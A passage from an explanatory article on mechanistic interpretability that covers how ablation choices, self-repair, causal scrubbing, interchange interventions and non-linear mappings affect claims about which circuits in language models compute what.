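| Zero | 0 | 0 | "False", very strongly, for both |
| Mean | 10 | 10 | No answer |
| Resampling from the opposite kind | 9.5 | 10.5 | The wrong answer |

Here, only replacing a component's output with its mean removes the signal without adding a misleading one. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's usual output level. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the averaged prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what it removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had averaged over their original sentences, each head's mean output would still have indicated that one name appears twice, which is the clue the model uses.

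Another option is to use the constant that does the least damage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) separates the harm from an ablation into lost information and "spoofing", which is harm from a misleading replacement value. Any loss that another replacement causes beyond that of the best constant is due to spoofing, though the best constant can still cause a little spoofing itself.

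Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these choices on one scale. For a pair of prompts with opposite answers, let $m$ be the midpoint of the component's two activations and $\Delta$ the step from its own value to the opposite one. Replacing the activation with $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component intact, 0 removes its signal and −1 reverses it. In the example above, zero ablation gives a dose of −20 on true statements, which reverses the signal and makes it twenty times as strong. On false statements it gives +20, which strengthens the right answer. The head would therefore look vital for true statements and useless for false ones, although it works equally well on both.

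Tests of circuits differ in more than their replacement values. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two used the same method. For instance, Wang and colleagues defined their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by switching off whole heads. When Miller and colleagues varied such choices on published circuits, the faithfulness scores often changed considerably, so a score of 87% means little unless the method is also given.

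### Self-repair

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. A researcher removes it, and later heads respond by adding 2 that they did not add before. The measured drop is only 1. The head's direct effect is 3, which is what it writes towards the answer itself, and its total effect is 1, which is what the output loses once the later layers have responded. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

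$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -1 - (-3) = 2$$

If we judged by the drop alone, we would think the head is a third as important as it is. We would also miss the later heads, because removing them from the intact model changes nothing.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight backup heads took over. They suspected that the backups developed because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, since a network trained this way would do better with spare parts.

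However, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late feedforward layers, which normally reduce the logit of the model's top answer, also reduced it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

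Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text when removing one head at a time. They found it for many later heads across several families of models. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overshot, so that the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from another component taking over. Before a transformer produces its output, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so everything else comes out slightly larger. If the right answer's logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it and the rescaling adds 2%, the new logit is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02, or 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, though they consider the figure rough.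 Zero ablation disturbs the rescaling most.

They also think the problem is manageable when the aim is only to find a circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if repair hides half of their effect. Borderline heads could still be wrongly included or left out.

### Backups or brakes

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 can also occur without a spare part. A later component might respond to the head by subtracting 2, and stop when the head is removed.

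| | Head | Later components | Total | Later components after removal | Total after removal | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backup starts up | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A brake is released | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general comes from parts that respond to the signal all along, rather than from spares that start up when another part fails. They gave four models statements to judge as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The team changed the signal in these neurons in steps, from intact to fully reversed, and measured how 81 later directions responded. If the directions were spares, their contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. For 68 of them, it followed roughly a straight line. Of these, 52 moved against the signal, including one in Gemma-2-9B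 that opposed the verdict by 2.1 in the intact model and came to support it by 3.9 as the team moved the signal toward full reversal.

This is good evidence about one task, measured at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the circuit for names, where seven of the ten heads they could reach responded linearly, in the opposite direction to the signal. But a linear response alone doesn't show that a head was suppressing the signal beforehand. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the eight backup heads together add 0.57 to the margin for the right name in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers are removed, so by this measure they were already helping before the removal. Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things. Gong, Lu and colleagues counted only what the heads write directly to the output.

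*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. These heads fetch information from earlier in the text. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more. At the same time, heads that suppress copying suppressed it less, and had almost stopped by the tenth removal.

The difference matters for a repair. A backup head could do the damaged head's work, whereas reducing the suppression of an answer restores nothing that the model had lost. A replacement part must also produce the signal that later components respond to. If it adds 3 to the right answer's score but the backups stay active and add 2, the total will be 5.

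Backups are hard to find because they do little until other heads are removed. Gong and colleagues' method removes each candidate head with and without the name movers in place, then ranks the heads by how much their effect grows when the name movers are missing. A true backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check that these heads compensate for the missing name movers, the team held the top eight at their original outputs while removing the name movers, and the margin fell by 0.90 more than when those eight were free to respond.

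Adding the same eight heads to a circuit without backups cut its incompleteness, measured by removing the name movers, from 0.47 to 0.24. A cruder method, which selected heads simply for their large effects after the removal, cut it to 0.18. But removing those heads changed the model quite differently from removing the known backups. A circuit can therefore score better on this completeness test even if it contains the wrong heads.

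### When the worse circuit scores higher

When researchers keep a circuit and ablate everything else, the remaining components receive inputs they would not get in normal use. One circuit may score higher than another because it performs better on these unusual inputs, even if it is a poorer account of the model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, from October 2026, examines how often this happens.

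The study covers 14 tasks, four in models with published circuits and ten in small networks with a known circuit. It compares pairs of circuits of the same size, since a larger one would have an advantage. A circuit's faithfulness score is based on how close its output probabilities are to the whole model's on 100 prompts. Its held-out score is how often it gives the same answer as the whole model on 100 other prompts. (In the task about years, the held-out score is the share of valid answers.) A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score has the lower held-out score.

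The researchers ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits that each method returned. These are the results for the four tasks with published circuits:

| Discovery method | Misranked with resampling | Average held-out loss in those pairs | Misranked with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% |
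| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% |
| Learned gates | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% |

With resampling, picking the circuit with the higher faithfulness score is wrong in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Most of these mistakes reduce agreement with the model by only one or two percentage points.

Ranking errors can be far more serious with zero ablation. In another experiment, the researchers swapped some connections in published circuits for others, keeping the size the same. For the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", resampling misranked 4.4% of pairs of these edited circuits, while zero ablation misranked 53.4%, about the same as chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit that scored higher was actually worse by 25.5 points on average. But zero ablation is not always the worst choice. In comparisons between the published circuit for names and edited versions of it, zero ablation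 misranked 3.9% of pairs and mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

To test whether the strange inputs caused the misrankings, the researchers selected 100 clear misrankings that had appeared on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the original activations on some of the connections outside them, trying up to 50 random selections for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, some selection produced the right order, and the correction held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring activations at about 5% of the possible places was enough. The 100 pairs were not a random sample, so the result doesn't show that 96% of all misrankings have this cause. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would also help. If restoring activations reversed those just as easily, that would suggest it changes rankings in general, whether or not they are correct.

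A more basic limit is that the held-out score also depends on an ablation. A circuit can't run on its own, so the researchers filled in the missing activations by resampling. It is therefore less surprising that the held-out score agrees more often with faithfulness under resampling than with faithfulness under zero ablation. The study shows that two reasonable tests often rank circuits differently, but it doesn't show which circuit is closer to what the model does. The researchers acknowledge that a circuit could match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

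The held-out score does seem to distinguish intact circuits from damaged ones. The known circuits in the ten small networks score between 97% and 100%. The circuit for names scores 99%, but versions with three-quarters of its connections swapped average 48%. So a gap of 25 points probably reflects a badly damaged circuit. A gap of one point is harder to interpret, especially as the published circuit for completing Python documentation scores only 34%.

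### A circuit for in-context learning

If a prompt contains a dozen sentences, with complaints labelled "bar" and compliments labelled "foo", a language model will label a new complaint "bar". It can't have memorised this rule, so it must learn it from the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters do this.

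In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers record at each label the class of the sentence before it. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety "reader" heads attend to labels whose recorded class matches and copy them. The readers are biased towards recent labels, and about two dozen "brake" heads correct for this by making the model less likely to output the latest one. If no label has appeared twice, the readers mostly attend to the first token of the prompt, and the model favours no label.

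Gao and Gao tested whether the heads they had identified were sufficient by keeping those heads and the late feedforward layers, and replacing the output of every other head with its output on a similar prompt. They measured the margin, a version of the logit difference that subtracts the log-probability of the wrong label from that of the right one.

| Heads kept (of 1,152) | Margin with labels like "foo" and "bar" | Margin with rarer labels like "quil" and "zorp" |
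|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 identified heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| A random set of about that size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 189 identified heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| A random set for comparison with the 189 | −0.09 | 0.16 |

Gao and Gao describe the 79 heads as keeping about 60% of the margin, and these figures work out to 49% and 59%. They replaced the other heads only at the final position, where the model gives its answer. The whole model was still running at every earlier position, including where it records the classes. The test therefore shows that these heads can read the record, but not that they can create it.

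The 189-head circuit adds to the 79 heads another 110 that Gao and Gao found using meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food". Its margin is more than twice that of the whole model because the heads it leaves out reduce the margin on balance. Gao and Gao consider the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. But it is less faithful than the smaller circuit by Wang and colleagues' definition, which counts a difference from the model in either direction. With labels like "foo" and "bar", its margin differs from the model's by 0.89, compared with 0.28 for the 79 heads and 0.64 for the random set. The 189 heads therefore match the model less closely than a random set that can hardly perform the task.

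There may also be no minimal circuit, at least in the sense of a short list of heads that each matter on their own. In Qwen3-4B, removing any single head lowers the margin by at most 0.14. No head adds more than 0.2 directly to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, 271 of the 288 late heads each change the margin by 0.03 or less when removed alone, but removing a set of 24 raises it by 1.90. Wang and colleagues use a looser definition, which counts a head as needed if it matters once others are gone, but Gao and Gao did not run that test. They describe groups of heads that work together instead of a minimal set.

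This makes repair awkward, because a mechanic would have to replace a whole group. Strengthening a few members doesn't fully make up for losing the others either. When Gao and Gao removed seventeen of twenty readers and quadrupled the output of the other three, they recovered about half of the lost margin with the rarer labels and much less with labels like "foo" and "bar".

### Controls

The most basic control is to remove a random set of the same size from the same layers. Removing twenty readers reduced the margin of Gao and Gao's model by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads changed it by 0.02. This comparison can also show that the test itself is faulty. Gao and Gao first replaced the removed heads' outputs with each head's average over ordinary text, and keeping the identified heads worked no better than keeping a random set or none. The replacement values were so far from normal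 that no set of heads could have passed, but without the random set, the result would have looked like a failure of the circuit. They also had to correct an error of up to 1 in the margin, caused by averaging over prompts with different pairs of labels.

Removing random heads can be too weak a comparison, because most heads do very little. Gong and colleagues therefore searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the three name movers in depth, in the damage caused by removing them, and in how far their removal shifted the output. Removing these trios did not expose the backups, which ranked above other heads only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

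Researchers also need to test their chosen heads on new prompts. If they pick the twenty heads with the largest effects on one sample, some will be included by luck, and the combined effect of all twenty will be smaller on the next sample. Gao and Gao confirmed each set of heads on prompts they had not used to choose it.

A result should also hold under more than one kind of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested necessity with zero ablation, then repeated the main experiments with averages instead of zeros, because zero is an arbitrary value. Gong and colleagues reran their search with the LayerNorm rescaling frozen, and their method picked out the backups in 98% of comparisons, up from 94%, so rescaling can't explain that result.

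Finally, the damage should be specific. Removing enough of any network will break any behaviour, so researchers need to check behaviours that the circuit is not supposed to affect. After removing the detector of right-facing heads, they need to check that the network still recognises animals facing left. They also need to remove a comparable detector from the same layer instead, to see whether the network still recognises animals facing right.

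## Checking what a part computes

Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a component, but not what the component computes. Someone replacing a damaged part needs to know both, because the substitute has to produce the right value on every input. To test a claim about a component's function, researchers set the component to a different value instead of removing it, and check whether the network's output changes as it should if the claim is true.

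### Interchange interventions

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates the method with a small network that adds three numbers. Suppose someone thinks the network adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal, *S*, and then adds the third. They write this as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it determines. Here the first two inputs determine *S*, and *S* and the third input determine the output. They also have to say which component holds *S*, for instance a neuron called L3. The test goes like this:

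1. Work through the algorithm on the input 1, 3, 5. *S* is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Work through it on 4, 5, 6. *S* is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Go back to 1, 3, 5, but change *S* to 9. The output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on 1, 3, 5 with L3 set to the activation it has on 4, 5, 6, and see whether the output is 14.

This is an interchange intervention. The two sums equal 9 and 15, so a network that outputs 14 is not just solving one of them. Wang and colleagues used the same logic when they gave the S-inhibition heads a signal from a sentence with the names in a different order.

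Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. It can reveal differences between networks that ordinary testing misses. Suppose networks A and B both output L1 + L3. In A, L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers and L1 holds the third. In B, L3 also holds half of the third number, and L1 holds the other half. Both networks add all three numbers correctly. The table shows what happens on the input 1, 3, 5 when L3 takes its activation from another input.

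| Input that supplies L3 | Algorithm | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 14 | 14 | 14.5 |
| 2, 2, 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 6, 1, 1 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Network A scores 100% and network B scores 25%, because B matches the algorithm only when both inputs have the same third number. Setting L3 to zero would make both networks' answers wrong, so an ablation would suggest that L3 matters without revealing the leak. If someone replaced L3 in B with a part that adds the first two numbers, B would output 6.5 for 1 + 3 + 5 instead of 9.

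The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree on every possible swap for every variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares studying a network to studying the weather or an economy, where huge numbers of small variables interact and a useful account must describe larger ones. In this theory, activation patching is a simple case in which the algorithm has only one variable between input and output.

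In practice, researchers have to find the component that holds *S*, and it may not be a neuron. Suppose one neuron holds *S* + *c* and another holds *S* − *c*, where *c* is the third number. Swapping either neuron changes both quantities, but half the sum of the two activations is *S*. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to find such mixtures. The method uses a matrix to rotate the layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between inputs, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Because the search optimises the same score that later counts as evidence, researchers have to measure that score on fresh examples.

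### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually changes one or two variables while the rest of the network runs normally. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter test, which makes every replacement that a hypothesis permits, all in the same run.

Suppose a model takes three numbers and answers "yes" if the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two checks, and component C and the third number don't matter. On the input 5, 6, 7, the test may then replace A's activation with its activation on 8, 0, 4, because the first number is above 3 in both inputs. B's activation can come from 1, 9, 2, and C's from any input. The second and third numbers shouldn't affect A, so when the model computes A's activation for 8, 0, 4, the test replaces those two numbers with ones from another input.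 If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "yes" after all these replacements.

Redwood Research scored hypotheses by how much of the model's performance survived:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, and the shuffled loss comes from matching the model's answers with the wrong questions. A perfect explanation scores 100%.

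One experiment used a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check whether there are as many opening as closing parentheses and whether the string starts with an opening one, while a third head checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. The score was 88% when the hypothesis also specified where the first two heads get their information, 84% when it instead specified the third head's inputs, and 72% when it specified both. The score fell as the hypothesis became more specific because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements. The test that specified both combined as many as 51 inputs in a single run.

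The other experiment concerned induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In a two-layer model with no feedforward layers, this standard description recovered only 35% of the performance. The score rose to 86% after the team revised the description to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, allow more information through from the first layer, and treat three first-layer heads as a special case. The standard description, which many researchers had accepted, would therefore have been a poor specification for a replacement part.

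The meaning of the percentages is less clear. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote in the comments that he had thought he knew how to interpret them but was "pretty confused about this". He considered the negative results the work's main contribution. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and he regretted that the team had tried. A commenter replied that the method had given more encouraging results on toy models, where a published account of how a network does modular arithmetic held up well.

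A wrong hypothesis can also pass the test. If two features always occur together in the test data, the method never draws an input that has only one of them, so it cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. A substitute built for the wrong feature would work until it received an input with only one of the two.

An incomplete hypothesis can score well when the parts it leaves out cancel each other, as with the two weight pieces that changed the score of "her" by 5 in opposite directions. Redwood Research gives the negative name movers in GPT-2 small as a real example of parts that lead to this kind of error.

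Scrubbing can even reduce noise. Suppose two unwanted terms each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Their sum has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. If the test draws each term from a different input, the correlation disappears and the variance of the sum falls to 2. The scrubbed model may then do better than it should, making the hypothesis look more accurate even though it ignores a real correlation.

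As a remedy, Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis where it would change the result most. If adding a true detail about the negative heads lowers the score, the original hypothesis left out something that mattered.

### Fooling the bracket counter

Gao and colleagues tested their sparse circuits with mean ablation, but they think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. They also used one circuit to predict mistakes that nobody had yet seen the model make, which is a different kind of evidence for that circuit.

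The circuit closes lists in Python code, with a single bracket after a flat list and a double bracket after a list inside a list. An attention head in layer 2 has a channel that is active at every opening bracket. The head attends about equally to all earlier tokens, so its output is the average of that channel over the text so far, and later layers use this average as the nesting depth. A head in layer 4 favours the double bracket only if the average is above a threshold.

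An average is not a count, and the difference gives the circuit away. In the table, I have made up a threshold of 0.08.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's choice | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | Single | Single |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Double | Double |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | Single | Double |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 22 | 0.09 | Double | Single |

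Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the real model. For the long lists, they ran the whole model, not just the circuit, and its errors closely followed the activation of the channel that carries the average. This is strong evidence for the averaging step, because someone who knew only that the model closes brackets correctly would have had little reason to expect either mistake. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the description. The description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 connections to the rest of the network.

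Ordinary dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. These models may average over the text too, but the mistakes could have other causes, such as trouble attending to a distant bracket. Finding a direction in a dense model that weakens with length in the same way would be stronger evidence of averaging.

The diagnosis also helps to plan a repair. If someone replaced the average with a running total, long lists would no longer cause trouble, but a stray bracket in a comment still would.

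Gao and colleagues took a claim about the function of a sparse model's string-closing circuit and tested it in a dense model. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models. In the sparse model, one channel seemed to record whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark. On a double-quoted string, they changed this channel's activation to resemble its activation on a single-quoted one. When they translated the change into the dense model, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

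### Several explanations that all pass

Interchange interventions can confirm more than one algorithm for the same network. In a third adding network, three neurons copy the three inputs and the output adds them up in one step. We can propose that this network adds the first two numbers first, and that the first two neurons jointly hold the subtotal. If we run the network on 1, 3, 5 but give those two neurons the values they have on 4, 5, 6, the output is 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, as the algorithm predicts. We can also propose that the network adds the last two numbers first. Swapping the last two neurons in the same way gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, again as predicted. Starting with the first and last numbers works as well. All three algorithms score 100%, although the network never computes a subtotal.

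One circuit can also have several readings. The following network answers "yes" if exactly one of its inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1 and the other is 0:

$$u = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad v = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad \text{yes if } u - 2v > 0.5$$

The neuron *v* is active only when both inputs are 1. The neuron *u* might count how many inputs are 1, or it might only record whether any of them is. When we swap in values of *u* and *v* from other inputs, six combinations are possible, and the network's output is consistent with both interpretations in all six. A substitute for *u* that outputs 1 whenever any input is 1 would therefore work here, but it would fail if some other part of the network used *u* as a count.

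Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked how common this is by listing every candidate explanation for small networks that compute logical functions. According to Makou and colleagues' summary of the results, different circuits, different interpretations and different mappings between algorithm and network could all satisfy the field's usual criteria at once. This holds whether researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network.

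Makou and colleagues extracted 75 copying circuits from Pythia models, showing that the problem also occurs outside toy models. They concluded that the circuits do the same thing. Interchange interventions supported this, because the models' internal representations could be swapped between common and rare tokens. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement found the same pattern in all five models. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating a search several times and keeping only the edges that most runs select.

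### When the mapping does the work

The problem gets worse if the mapping between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The main conditions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and has, for each possible output, some activation that produces it.

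A swap through a mapping φ has the form

$$h_{\text{new}} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\varphi(h_{\text{base}}),\ \varphi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

where *h* is a layer's activation on the two inputs and the swap exchanges some of the coordinates. In distributed alignment search, φ is a rotation and can only mix directions. If φ can be any reversible function, it can in effect recover the inputs from the activations, work out what the algorithm would answer, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. It is like testing a dead water pump with a working one connected in line.

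Sutter and colleagues tested whether such mappings can be learned in practice, using the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the two names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tried to match the algorithm to Pythia models with between 31 and 410 million parameters. When the mapping was a small reversible neural network, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models whose weights were still random. Even after full training, only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters could do the task.

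In the largest model, the ability began to appear around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping gave a nearly perfect match throughout training. A linear mapping came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's performance. This makes the linear result seem more believable, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally.

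Testing on new sentences, as in the measurements above, didn't expose the problem. But accuracy fell sharply when the researchers trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on a completely separate set. The mapping seems to have learned about particular names instead of finding a variable that the model uses for names in general.

The choice of mapping also affects where a variable seems to be. In a three-layer network trained to compare two pairs of vectors, the result of each comparison seemed much harder to find in the last layer than in the first when the mapping was linear. With a non-linear mapping, the difference vanished. The same kind of mapping scored above 80% on an untrained version of the network.

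### Choosing between explanations

The simplest response is to restrict the mapping. If each variable must correspond to a single neuron, the network that copies its three inputs no longer counts as computing a subtotal. Most researchers allow directions as well as neurons, which assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues advise making this assumption when there is reason to believe it holds for the features being studied. However, there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and for those, researchers using a linear mapping could reject a correct explanation.

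Another option is to allow complicated mappings but prefer simple ones. Nobody has found a principled way to weigh simplicity against accuracy, so it is hard to say whether two extra layers are worth five more percentage points of accuracy. Researchers had the same problem with probes, small classifiers that try to read a property off a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself instead of reading it from the activations, and researchers never settled how powerful a probe should be.

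More tests help in some cases. Running the whole procedure on an untrained network is an easy control, and testing with unfamiliar names exposed a faulty mapping that familiar names had not. But no further swap between inputs could distinguish the two interpretations of *u* above, because they agree for every value that *u* and *v* can take.

Or one can accept several explanations, if each predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. This suits a repairer quite well, since it doesn't matter which description a working substitute came from. But descriptions that are equivalent for one behaviour can differ in their effects on another, for example when a part of the network uses *u* as a count.

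In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network's internal steps already form an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers should try to extract. Ordinary faithfulness requires only that an explanation match the network's outputs, but explanatory faithfulness also requires its intermediate values to closely match the network's activations layer by layer. This would rule out an explanation that relies on subtotals the network never computes. But comparing a variable in an algorithm with a vector of activations still requires a mapping between them, and the definition doesn't specify how complicated that mapping may be.

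### Networks with known answers

Because the true algorithm of a trained network is unknown, researchers also test their methods on networks whose algorithm they chose themselves. Tracr, a compiler Google DeepMind built for this purpose, turns a program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention and feedforward layers can do. Researchers then know what every component does, but the weights are much tidier than those training would produce.

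InterpBench aims to provide networks with known circuits and more natural weights. It trains each network to implement a chosen algorithm, using interchange intervention training. This method copies activations from one input's run into another's, as in the test for *S*, and uses gradient descent to push the output towards the one the algorithm predicts. InterpBench adds a penalty if components outside the intended circuit affect the answer. The ten small networks in the misranking study came from this collection.

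MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, mainly uses ordinary language models. Since their true circuits are unknown, it scores a proposed circuit by how well it preserves the model's behaviour. Makou and colleagues report that a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients has the best average score, and that other attribution methods scored nearly as well. A separate part of the benchmark tests how well methods locate a given variable inside a layer. Aaron Mueller and colleagues, who built MIB, found that distributed alignment search did this best, and that features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

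Success on artificial networks only partly carries over to trained models. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal tests to six published circuits, checking whether each preserved the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depended on it, and whether it contained anything unnecessary. Circuits that people had built into a model came close to meeting these criteria ideally, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees. A method's best settings can also change, as ACDC's did when its inventors moved from compiled networks to language models.

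A method that fails on a compiled network is suspect, but one that succeeds may still fail on networks with superposition and self-repair, which compiled networks lack. InterpBench is more realistic, but it may make methods based on interchange interventions look better than they are, because its networks were trained to give the right results under those interventions.

### When two findings support the same mechanism

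Two teams may find different circuits for the same behaviour, perhaps in different models. The circuits may still implement the same mechanism, and the overlap between their edges is a poor guide to whether they do. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the field now needs rules for building cumulative knowledge from such local findings, and note that neuroscience faces the same difficulty.

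Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to decide whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They make variants of each model by altering components that its circuit doesn't use. They then take two variants of one model and a variant of the other, and ask whether the two siblings have more similar activations than the unrelated pair. If both models use the same algorithm, the siblings should be closer only about half the time. If *p* is the share of comparisons in which they are closer, the score is

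$$1 - |2p - 1|$$

which is 1 when *p* is 0.5, 0.2 when *p* is 0.9, and 0 when the siblings are always closer.

Sun and Toneva checked the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six transformers by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 variants of each. The sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average with one another and 0.01 with the counting ones. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the averages were 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models.

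The method depends on knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so a mistake in identifying the circuit could affect the comparison. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-2's ordinary next-token prediction scored 0.48 against the task of naming a word's part of speech, higher than the sorting algorithms scored against one another.

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, instead propose writing each finding in a common logical form. One half of the description records what the components do, based on their measured effects and the kinds of token they handle. The other half gives rules about the circuit's structure, which a program learns from examples. The rules leave out details such as layer numbers, so they can apply to models of different sizes.

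We can then compare two descriptions with a test called θ-subsumption. One rule subsumes another if filling in its blanks turns all of its conditions into conditions of the other. For example, "some early head feeds some later head" subsumes "early head 2.2 feeds later head 5.5, which copies a token", because we can fill in 2.2 and 5.5 for the two heads. The second rule doesn't subsume the first, because the first has no condition about copying. If one general rule subsumes the descriptions of two circuits, the circuits may implement the same mechanism.

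The structural rules separated different kinds of circuit much better than standard graph comparisons, and they carried over to other model sizes and families. The functional descriptions also distinguished tasks that models solve mainly by copying through attention from those in which feedforward layers link one item to another. A hard test would be to apply the scheme to Makou and colleagues' copying circuits. If it assigned different mechanisms to circuits found by repeated searches of one model, those differences would reflect arbitrary variation in the search rather than differences in how the model works.

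## Replacing a part with a substitute built from the explanation

A mechanic can test a description of a broken pump by building a new pump from it, fitting it and seeing whether the engine stays cool. Researchers have run similar experiments on neural networks by replacing a component and measuring how much the network's behaviour changes. They have used three kinds of substitute: parts of other networks, new components trained to imitate the old ones, and components written from a description. Only the last kind tests whether the description is right, because a borrowed part or a trained copy can work even if nobody knows what it computes. Borrowed parts and trained copies can still reveal a good deal about the component's interface with the rest of the network.

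### Borrowing a part from another network

Model stitching joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015 to study whether two networks store information in equivalent ways. The combined network rarely works if the halves are connected directly, even when the two original networks do the same job. Suppose networks A and B both return their input unchanged. A has the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), in that order, and subtracts the second from the first. B has the same neurons in the opposite order and subtracts the first from the second. If we connect A's neurons to B's output step, an input of 3 gives −3. A small adapter that swaps the two values fixes this.

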